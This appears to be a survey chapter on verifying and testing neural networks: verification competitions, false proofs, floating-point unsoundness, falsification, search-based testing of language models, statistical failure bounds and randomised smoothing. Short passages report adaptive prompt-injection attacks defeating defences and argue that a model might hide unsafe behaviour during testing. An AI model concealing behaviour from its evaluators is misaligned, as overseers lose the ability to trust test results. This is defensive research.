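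Changing the architecture can help more than changing the training. The comparison by Melis and colleagues includes SortNet, a network without ReLU units whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. Its prediction is therefore certified whenever the predicted class's score exceeds every other score by more than twice the largest allowed change to a pixel. For pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its ordinary accuracy is 54.8% and its certified accuracy is 40.4%, higher than that of any ReLU network in the comparison. For changes of up to 2/255, its certified accuracy is only 56.9%, well below that of the best ReLU networks.

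## What verification tools can prove today

Most published figures for certified accuracy come from researchers testing networks they trained themselves. Each year since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run many verification tools on a shared set of tasks. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 requirements and finding counterexamples to another 1,182.

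### How the competition works

Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The tool must either prove that the requirement holds for every permitted input or return an input that breaks it. A benchmark is a group of related instances, such as 200 images for the same pair of classifiers. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally add up to no more than six hours.

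The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with many processor cores or one with fewer cores and a graphics processor. Ten of the thirteen tools in 2026 used a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. On one benchmark of 1,080 instances, the tool NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of −3,270 points. Speed earns no extra points, and every benchmark has the same weight in the final ranking.

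The 2025 competition used the same scoring and machines as the 2026 one, and α,β-CROWN also won (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eight teams entered, and the main track had 16 benchmarks, compared with 24 in 2026. Participants vote on which benchmarks to include, so the total number of solved instances does not measure progress from one year to the next.

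Vibecheck, a newcomer, took second place in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It solved 3,108 instances and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

### From aircraft advisories to photographs

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on seven of the 24 benchmarks, using figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
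| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
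| VGG16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 45 ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has six layers of 50 units. When researchers first verified these networks, an instance took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. Listing every linear region would be infeasible even with five inputs, because the general bound for networks of this size allows about $10^{51}$ regions. Branch and bound avoids this because it can certify many regions at once.

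A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is 36 times larger than the biggest CIFAR-100 network, but α,β-CROWN proved 15 of its 18 requirements in under 30 seconds each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. Some of these requirements allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to the whole image. The difficulty for branch and bound depends on how many units the permitted changes make unstable, and changing a single pixel may affect very few.

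The type of network also affects what tools can prove. No tool proved any requirement for the traffic-sign networks, in which most weights are limited to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy.

### Logical formulas as networks

SAT ReLU tests the tools on the kind of problem used in the hardness proofs. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer. A formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ possible assignments. Four tools nevertheless solved all 100 instances, and α,β-CROWN typically took a second or less.

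This is consistent with NP-hardness, because random formulas with 100 variables are small for modern logic solvers and the networks have at most 700 hidden units. A benchmark of this size can't show where the exponential growth begins.

The weaker tools were much worse at finding proofs than counterexamples. NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, found a counterexample for every satisfiable formula but proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. This pattern is expected, because safe networks may have no short proofs of safety.

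### How far this is from language models

The largest language models whose sizes are public have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16, the largest network in the competition. The gap is wider for the networks in the vision-transformer benchmark, which share the basic design of language models but have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers also replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. Even though each pixel could change by at most one brightness level, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances unsolved.

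The safeNLP benchmark shows what tools can currently prove about text. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies that list. One version detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine. Each instance uses the smallest box that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. A tool tries to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

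Such a proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or a rewording that falls outside the box. A counterexample may be a point in the box that no sentence would produce. None of the 24 main benchmarks includes a requirement for model-generated text.

### Whether the instances are typical

α,β-CROWN's overall success rate of 94% is not the probability that it would solve an instance for some new network. Almost a third of all the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. Without them, the rate is 91%. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 190 come from five image-classification benchmarks.

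Other choices make the competition harder than everyday use. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes every image that a basic linear relaxation could certify. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant that tries an attack and then linear relaxation without splitting, still solved 46% of the main track. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

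One benchmark shows how much the choice of test instances affects a verifier's failure rate. Konstantin Kaulen took six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 5% of them. Kaulen then built a benchmark of 60 instances from the same six networks, choosing most of them from the slow or unsolved cases, and in the competition α,β-CROWN failed to solve 22 of these, or 37%. In the full runs, the share of timeouts varied between networks from 1.3% to 14.3%, and a wider version of one network had more than twice as many timeouts as the original.

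But the same tool could certify almost nothing for the adversarially trained networks that Melis and colleagues tested. The competition results are therefore good evidence that many practical instances are far easier than the worst case, but they don't help much in predicting how a tool will perform on a new kind of network.

### False proofs

A claimed proof is harder to check than a counterexample, because the tools are not required to output the proof itself. The organisers count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

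Under this rule, a tool can get credit for answers that are not proofs. The tool SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most promising ones for more extreme outputs, and reports success if every output it finds stays within the limits. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. The competition credited SobolBox with 204 proved requirements because no other tool found a counterexample to them.

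The vision-transformer benchmark is especially vulnerable to false claims of proof. Its designers removed nearly all the images for which they could find an adversarial example, so a tool that always answered "proved" would get a full score. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, typically in a little over a second each, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT's results may be correct, but we can't confirm that from this benchmark. In 2023 the tool Marabou also reported verifying every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, and its results later turned out to be unsound.

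In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verification tools on requirements they knew were false. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify planted inputs by a narrow margin while resisting attack everywhere else nearby. They attacked the networks using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a standard collection of other attacks, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples in regions where these attacks found nothing. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from an input the network classified correctly, although the permitted changes were 0.2 and 0.5.

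Three established verifiers reported some of these false requirements as proved. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each made this error in 10 cases when using their usual splitting method, and the 2023 version of Marabou made it in 29. The errors occurred only in a few types of network. No tool gave a false proof for the simpler networks, which make up most of the benchmark.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were wrong for the same reason. Both used a software package that made an incorrect assumption about one type of layer, and its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues reported it. Two tools that agree may therefore share a mistake, which weakens the competition's method of checking them against each other. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

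The 2026 competition included 60 instances of this kind. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 requirements and gave one wrong answer. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The worst score came from an early version of a new tool, Agate, which had a bug in how it wrote counterexamples.

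A more reliable solution would be for each tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. Some verifiers already do this, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term goal for the competition. But the proofs may be very long, and the checker must also be correct.

### Counterexamples at the edge of a limit

Rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Suppose an output of 0.6 or more is unsafe. One tool reports a proof of safety, and another returns an input whose computed output is 0.59995. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so they could have accepted both answers.

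In 2026 the organisers changed this rule. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output is 0.6 or more, the counterexample is valid and the tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, as in this example, the tool that found the input still earns 10 points, but the tool that claimed a proof loses none.

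The fixed software also rounds its results, so it doesn't give the network's exact mathematical output. Another version of the software might give a different verdict for inputs very close to the limit.

### Real numbers and deployed networks

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 when added from left to right, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

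*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier that is sound for a network computed with real numbers can be unsound for the same network once deployed. The deployed network's precision and order of operations depend on the processor, the software and even the number of inputs processed together. When many calculations run in parallel, the order may also change between runs.

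Researchers built versions of a digit classifier that behave differently depending on details of the system running them. The same network could classify 98.11% of test images correctly on one system and 0.11% on another. The researchers then tested ten verifier set-ups, including several of the best-known methods, and each failed to detect the harmful behaviour in at least two of the four types of test.

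These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually small, and a tester can allow for them. For example, if a proof shows that the output never exceeds 0.55, and rounding can change it by at most 0.01, then a limit of 0.6 still holds. But the tester also needs to prove the 0.01 bound, because Szász and colleagues show that an attacker can make the rounding difference as large as they like. That proof matters most when the network comes from someone the tester doesn't trust.

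The problem is easier if the network always runs in exactly the same way. Interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network, provided the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every order that might occur. Szász and colleagues suspect that even finding the order that gives the most extreme sum is NP-hard.

### Verifying the code itself

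Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Software verifiers already check ordinary programs for errors and take floating-point arithmetic into account. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

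Some networks use the SoftSign function, $x/(|x| + 1)$, in place of ReLU. With real numbers, its value never falls as $x$ increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 for $x = 15$ but about 0.93749994 for $x = 15.000003$. A proof that relied on the function never falling would therefore be wrong for the program that actually runs, even though the error is tiny.

The correct answers for all 912 programs were known in advance, some from how the programs were constructed and others from exhaustive testing. Exhaustive testing is possible for a function of one 32-bit number because it has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs. On average, the software verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

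Some tools had trouble with standard mathematical functions. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for them, but this made little difference. Most tools did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the release of an earlier version of the neural network benchmark. The current version became part of the main international competition for software verifiers in 2026.

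## Testing by searching for failures

Falsification means searching for an input that breaks a requirement. The tester only needs to run the system and score the result, so the method works on systems that verification tools cannot yet handle, such as a complete simulated car or a chatbot. One failure proves that the system breaks the requirement. But falsification generally cannot prove that no failures exist, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out.

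### Turning a requirement into a number

Testers of control systems often write requirements in signal temporal logic because it measures how close a run came to failing, which a pass/fail result does not. It assigns each run a margin called its robustness, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. If a car's speed must never exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of two simulated runs with top speeds of 119.6 and 120.2. Their robustness is 0.4 and −0.2, so the second is a counterexample.

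In general, "always" takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" takes the largest. Suppose a car must always keep a safe braking distance from the vehicle ahead. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, use a formula that gives this distance in metres as

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2 \times 5} + 0.2\,v_f + 5,$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles in metres per second. It assumes that both can brake at 5 m/s², that the follower reacts within 0.2 seconds, and that 5 metres should remain between them at the end. The robustness of a run is then the smallest value of the gap minus $d_{\text{safe}}$. In the following run, the leading vehicle brakes for one second and the tested car responds only after that second.

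| Time | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Gap | Safe distance | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 40 m | 10 m | 30 m |
| 1 s | 20 m/s | 25 m/s | 37.5 m | 32.5 m | 5 m |
| 2 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 35 m | 9 m | 26 m |

The robustness is 5 metres. If the cars start 36 metres apart, it falls to 1 metre, and at 34 metres it is −1, which breaks the requirement. The cars don't crash in any of these runs, but the search can follow the falling robustness towards the failure.

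Some requirements give the search much less guidance. For example, one requires the car to stay below a speed of 50 for the first 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. Its robustness is the larger of the amount by which the engine exceeds 3,000 rpm and the margin by which the car stays below 50. If the engine reaches 3,400 rpm and the car reaches a speed of 45, the robustness is 400, and small changes in speed don't affect it. Requirements about gears cause a similar problem because a gear is a whole number, so the robustness stays the same until a gear changes.

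### Local and global search

If the tester can compute the gradient of the loss, the simplest method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For a smooth loss and small enough steps, it approaches a point where the gradient is zero, typically a local maximum. The loss there may be far below the worst-case loss.

The earlier example network, $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, has its maximum of 0.5 at $x = 1/2$. The search never moves from a negative starting point, because the slope there is zero, but from a point between 0 and 1 it gets within one step of the maximum. Random restarts solve the problem here, since half of them work. But if the network adds up 20 copies of $f$, each with its own input, all 20 inputs must start above zero, so only about one random start in a million reaches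 the maximum.

Many simulators do not provide gradients, so testers use methods that need only the score of each run. An evolutionary search keeps a population of simulator settings, combines the most promising ones and changes some values at random. Simulated annealing changes one candidate at a time and sometimes accepts a worse result, but less often as the search goes on. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs so far, then tries settings where the model predicts low robustness or its prediction is very uncertain.

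These methods can escape a local optimum, but their guarantees are weak. Simulated annealing converges to the global optimum if it reduces its acceptance of worse solutions slowly enough, but this can take longer than trying every option. An evolutionary search will eventually find any failure region of positive volume if its random changes can always reach every part of the input space, but so will random sampling. Error bounds for Bayesian optimisation assume that the loss is as smooth as the statistical model requires. In practice, testers often stop when the search stops improving. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats 300 iterations of simulated annealing without improvement as a sign of a local minimum, but the search would also stop improving at the global minimum.

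### Adaptive stress testing

The failure with the lowest robustness may almost never happen. In simulated traffic, an oncoming car can always swerve across at the last moment and cause a crash that no driver could avoid. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead.

Lee and colleagues treat this search as a Markov decision process in which the agent plays against the tested system. At each step it chooses a disturbance $x$, such as a gust of wind or a movement by another driver, which has probability density $p(x \mid s)$ in state $s$. Its reward is

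$$R = \begin{cases} \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at each step before the end,} \\ R_E & \text{at the end, if the system has failed,} \\ -d & \text{at the end, if it has not,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among failures the total reward is greatest for the most likely sequence of disturbances.

For example, let $R_E = 10$ and give each disturbance a plain probability. A failure that needs three disturbances of probability 0.1 scores 10 − 6.9 = 3.1. One that needs a disturbance of probability 0.0001 and two of probability 0.9 scores only 0.6. A safe run with three disturbances of probability 0.9 and a miss distance of 2 scores −2.3. The agent therefore chooses the first failure. With $R_E = 0$, it would choose the safe run, so the bonus for failure must be large enough for failures to outscore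 safe runs.

The method also works when the agent can't see the simulator's internal state. The agent then chooses the seeds for the simulator's random numbers, and can return to any earlier point by replaying the same seeds. Lee and colleagues search over sequences of seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which favours branches with high rewards but still tries those it has rarely explored. The search converges to the optimum as the number of runs grows without limit, but there is no bound for a fixed number of runs.

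They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, by using the method to look for likely near-collisions. A variant runs two simulators in parallel to find encounters in which the new system fails but its predecessor does not. All such results depend on the probabilities assigned to the disturbances. If the model underestimates how often pilots respond late, the search will rank the resulting failures too low.

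### Covering the input space with a grid

A grid of tests does give a guarantee if the loss changes slowly enough. Suppose each input consists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that changing each number by at most $r$ changes the loss by at most $Lr$. The tester spaces the test points $\eta/L$ apart along each axis, so every input lies within $\eta/L$ of some test point, and its loss is at most $\eta$ above the loss at that point. If the highest loss on the grid is $M$, no input has a loss above $M + \eta$.

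Each axis has about $L/\eta$ points, so the whole grid has about

$$\left(\frac{L}{\eta}\right)^d$$

points. For $L/\eta = 10$, this is 100 points for two inputs and $10^{20}$ for twenty. At a thousand simulations a second, the first grid takes a tenth of a second and the second takes three billion years. A better arrangement puts each point at the centre of a cell of width $2\eta/L$, which halves the number of points per axis. Twenty inputs then need $5^{20}$ tests, or about 95 trillion, which would still take 3,000 years.

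No deterministic choice of tests can do appreciably better for every function with the same $L$. If the input space is divided into cells slightly wider than $2\eta/L$ and there are fewer tests than cells, at least one cell contains no test. The loss could be zero everywhere except in that cell, where it rises at rate $L$ to a peak just above $\eta$. Choosing each test after seeing the earlier results does not help, because those results are all zero.

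The tester also needs an upper bound on $L$, and a tight one is hard to compute for many networks. If a gear change makes the robustness jump, no finite $L$ exists and the guarantee does not apply.

### Comparisons on control systems

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares falsification tools on simulated control systems. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The table shows how many runs found a failure for three requirements in 2026 (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). The reinforcement-learning tool used at most 100 simulations per run.

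| Requirement | Random sampling | Search on a learned model (ARIsTEO) | Simulated annealing (ATheNA) | Tree search (ForeSee) | Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 10 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| The last two of five cars repeatedly return to a safe gap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

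The first requirement is hard to break because even full throttle exceeds the limit only slightly, so only a tiny part of the input space causes failures. GLLMPro, a tool that asks a language model to propose inputs, broke this requirement on the first simulation in all ten runs. On the second requirement, random sampling did better than four tools that are more sophisticated, including GLLMPro, which succeeded in nine runs. The organisers did not name an overall winner.

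Every tool in a competition can miss a failure. In the 2026 competition, no tool broke the requirement that a steam condenser's pressure stay between 87 and 87.5 at the end of a simulation. FReaK, which did not enter that year, had broken it in all ten of its runs in 2025, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK learns an approximate model of the system and computes which outputs that model can reach. But according to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), FReaK failed to break two requirements in the 2024 competition that a search based on decision trees could break.

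Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as a falsifier on 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, with only 100 simulations per run. It matched or beat the best competition tool on 14 requirements, and for six it found a violation on the first simulation in every run. Much of this success came from using the meaning of the inputs. A smaller model took 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit of 120 when the inputs had only numbers, but 1.4 after the researchers added the names "throttle" and "brake" and stated the requirement.

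The language model did badly where such knowledge was less useful. It broke a requirement for a magnet controller in only one run out of ten, while random sampling broke it in every run, after 39 simulations on average. There was also one gear requirement that the language model never broke, but that random sampling broke once with its larger budget.

In driving simulators, the objective can matter as much as the search algorithm. Humeniuk and colleagues gave each method 4,000 evaluations to control another car and cause crashes with the tested one. They counted only valid failures, which exclude crashes where the other car cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance. An evolutionary search over fixed sequences of manoeuvres found more valid failures than random actions did. It also found more than a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for every crash, even though that agent could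 react to the tested car. An agent rewarded only for valid failures found more than either. Adding an evolutionary search over starting positions and speeds increased the number of valid failures by a further 60–70%.

*DreamTest* (2026) predicts failures with a learned model of the environment and checks only 50 candidates in the real simulator. On the driving task DonkeyCar, ranking candidates by predicted failure revealed 12.2 new failures per run, compared with 3.8 for an evolutionary search using the same predictions. The evolutionary search tended to get stuck near known failures, though it worked well on other tasks.

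### Comparisons on language models

Search also finds more failures in language models than fixed or random tests do. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. Their method uses up to 200 ordinary questions per transcript and selects the next type of question based on earlier results. It found faulty answers to 7.1% of its questions, compared with 2.9% of random questions.

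The search deliberately concentrates on difficult questions, so these percentages do not estimate how often users get faulty answers. They also depend on another language model that judges the answers. On a separate test set, 85% of the answers it marked as faulty were faulty, and it caught 81% of all faulty answers.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) reports over a million tests on five systems, including in-car assistants. An evolutionary search that varied the content and style of requests found substantially more failures than random testing in nearly all of the 18 set-ups.

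The difference is especially important when the tests involve an attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studies defences against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. For one model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the strongest attack adapted to the defence succeeded 41.8% of the time. Some defences that looked very strong against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

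When running a test takes more resources than writing it, testers may choose among existing tests instead of writing new ones. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), selecting a fifth of the tasks by predicted difficulty found 53 failures for one coding agent, compared with about 27 when the tasks were selected at random.

### Coverage and failures

Testers often want to measure how thoroughly they have searched. A coverage measure gives the share of some set, such as a network's units or the possible combinations of input features, that the tests have reached. *Science of Safe AI* lists the lack of adequate coverage measures as a weakness of testing.

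Neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test activates, can reach 100% even when the tests miss the worst case. In the example network $f$, the single test $x = 1$ activates both units but gives an output of 0, while the maximum is 0.5.

According to Sorokin and colleagues, eight features with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, and testing them all would take more than 20 days at five seconds per test. Even then, most sentences would be untested, because each combination stands for many possible sentences. In their experiments, a search that aimed to cover combinations found far fewer failures than the evolutionary search in nearly all set-ups.

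They also tested a version of their method that rewards inputs that differ from the failures already found. On all five systems, it found fewer failures than the ordinary evolutionary search but more types of failure. A developer who wants to fix the causes may learn more from ten different failures than from a hundred similar ones. In driving tests by Humeniuk and colleagues, an evolutionary search over starting conditions found 31% more failures than a random search for one of the cars, but not significantly more types.

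Coverage can be more useful as one part of a search. Khairy and colleagues give each type of question the score

$$\hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{k}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of questions so far, $k$ is the number of this type, and $\hat\mu$ is the type's success rate at revealing failures, with half credit for near misses. After 100 questions, a type that revealed ten failures in 50 attempts scores 0.50, while one that revealed none in four attempts scores 1.07. The search therefore tries the neglected type next. If it keeps finding nothing, that type's score falls and the search returns to more productive ones.

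The results suggest that high input coverage is a poor predictor of how many failures a search finds. The evidence is indirect because these experiments compared whole search methods and did not vary coverage alone.

### What an unsuccessful search supports

If a search finds no failures, this proves that the system passed on every input the search tried. With a known Lipschitz constant, the result extends to nearby inputs. Any broader conclusion depends on how likely the same search would be to find a failure if one existed.

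Suppose a tester initially gives even odds that a system has a failure. If the search would find an existing failure 80% of the time, an unsuccessful search reduces the probability of a failure from 50% to about 17%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%. A search that runs many simulations can still have a low chance of finding a failure. In 15,000 simulations over ten runs, random sampling found no violation of the requirement on the gap between the last two cars, although two other tools found violations in eight runs out of ten.

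Testers can estimate a search's detection rate by planting known failures in similar systems, as Zhou and colleagues did for verification tools. But a search that finds planted failures may still miss natural ones of a different kind.

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for general-purpose language models, because the possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. A model might also hide unsafe behaviour during testing, and even a high detection rate on ordinary faults would be little evidence that the tests could detect this. Navaie recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests, including tests by independent researchers. In a small pilot review of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or external attack on its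 central claim.

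## Estimating how often a system fails

A tester can draw inputs at random from $D$, the distribution of inputs the system will receive in use, and try to show that the system fails on such an input with probability at most $p$. This conclusion is weaker than safety on every input, but broader than what a directed search supports when it finds no failures. The number of tests needed depends only on $p$ and the confidence the tester wants, not on how many inputs or parameters the system has, so the difficulty of finding worst-case inputs is no obstacle.

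### What a clean test supports

If each test fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $N$ tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

By the rule of three, if a system passes $N$ tests without a failure, its failure probability $p$ is below $3/N$ with 95% confidence. This means that a system with a failure probability above $3/N$ would fail at least one of the $N$ tests at least 95% of the time. The confidence level is not the probability that this particular system's $p$ is below $3/N$, which also depends on how plausible a high failure rate was before the tests.

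For $N = 10{,}000$ the limit is 0.0003, so a system that passes all 10,000 tests could still fail 300,000 times in a billion requests. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses takes three billion tests without a failure. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% for the same limit takes only 2.3 times as many tests. If the system fails one of the $N$ tests, the 95% limit rises from $3/N$ to about $4.7/N$.

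The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each one 100 times. If all the versions of a question pass or fail together, the 10,000 tests provide only as much information as 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3%.

The $3/N$ bound also assumes that the tester reports every attempt. If a developer tests 20 versions of a system, each with a failure probability of exactly $3/N$, and uses fresh tests each time, there is a 64% chance that at least one version shows no failures. Finally, the bound assumes that every failure is detected. The automatic judge that Khairy and colleagues used on meeting assistants caught 81% of faulty answers. If a judge with that detection rate finds no failures, the upper bound is $3.7/N$ instead of $3/N$.

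### When the inputs change

The limit holds only for $D$. If conditions change so that no input becomes more than $c$ times as likely as before, the failure probability is at most $cp$, but testers rarely know $c$. Suppose a system fails on every request of a certain kind and on no others, and one request in a million is of that kind. A test of 10,000 requests will almost certainly include none of them, so testers will see no failures. If the share later rises to one in a thousand, the system will fail a thousand times as often.

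An adversary is the extreme case because $c$ has no limit. An attacker who knows one failing input can send it every time, which makes the failure probability 1. Even an attacker who guesses at random can succeed by making many attempts. If $p$ is 0.0003, the highest value compatible with the clean test, 10,000 random attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A small $p$ is therefore very poor evidence about attacks, even though it is useful evidence about accidents.

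### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an estimated probability into a claim about every small change to an input, including changes that an adversary chooses. Take any classifier $f$, such as an image network. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs $f$ on the result, and returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

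$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

alters the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For σ = 0.5, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two values are 2.33 and −2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16.

The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy images. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud by $r$. Since the old and new clouds overlap, a class that is very common in one cannot be very rare in the other. In the worst case, the boundary of class A is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change, and the probability of class A falls to

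$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers it from 99% to no less than 91%. It can reach 50% only at a length of 1.16.

The argument doesn't depend on how $f$ works internally, so it applies to networks of any size. It is consistent with the hardness results because the method replaces $f$ with $g$. The noise ensures that the class probabilities that determine $g$'s output vary gradually with the input, even where $f$ changes abruptly.

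The tester still has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. If $f$ gives class A on all 299 noisy copies, the tester can be 95% confident that $p_A$ is above 0.99 and $p_B$ is below 0.01. Ten thousand copies without an exception raise the certified radius to about 1.72, and a million raise it to 2.26, which is about a third larger for a hundred times as many samples.

The certificate applies only to $g$, not to $f$ without the noise. At this confidence level, it also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong for each image. Each decision by $g$ requires running $f$ many times, and the noise that makes the radius large also makes $f$ less accurate by hiding detail. A radius measured in Euclidean distance can also seem larger than it is. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them moves each by only about five brightness levels out of 255.

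### Estimating rare failures without running the system

Sampling is of little use for probabilities far below $1/N$. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's weights instead, a problem called low probability estimation. AIcrowd, a platform that runs a contest with ARC on estimating networks' average outputs from their weights, also cautions against relying on tests because a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to be fooled by a staged one.

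The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme. A model $M$ turns an input $x$ into an output, and a detector $C$ marks that output as catastrophic (1) or not (0). Training adjusts $M$ to lower the average of $C(M(x))$ over the distribution $D$, while another process adjusts $D$ to raise it. The second process searches for the distribution on which failures are most common, so the result depends less on one choice of $D$. But both steps require an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and estimating it by sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare.

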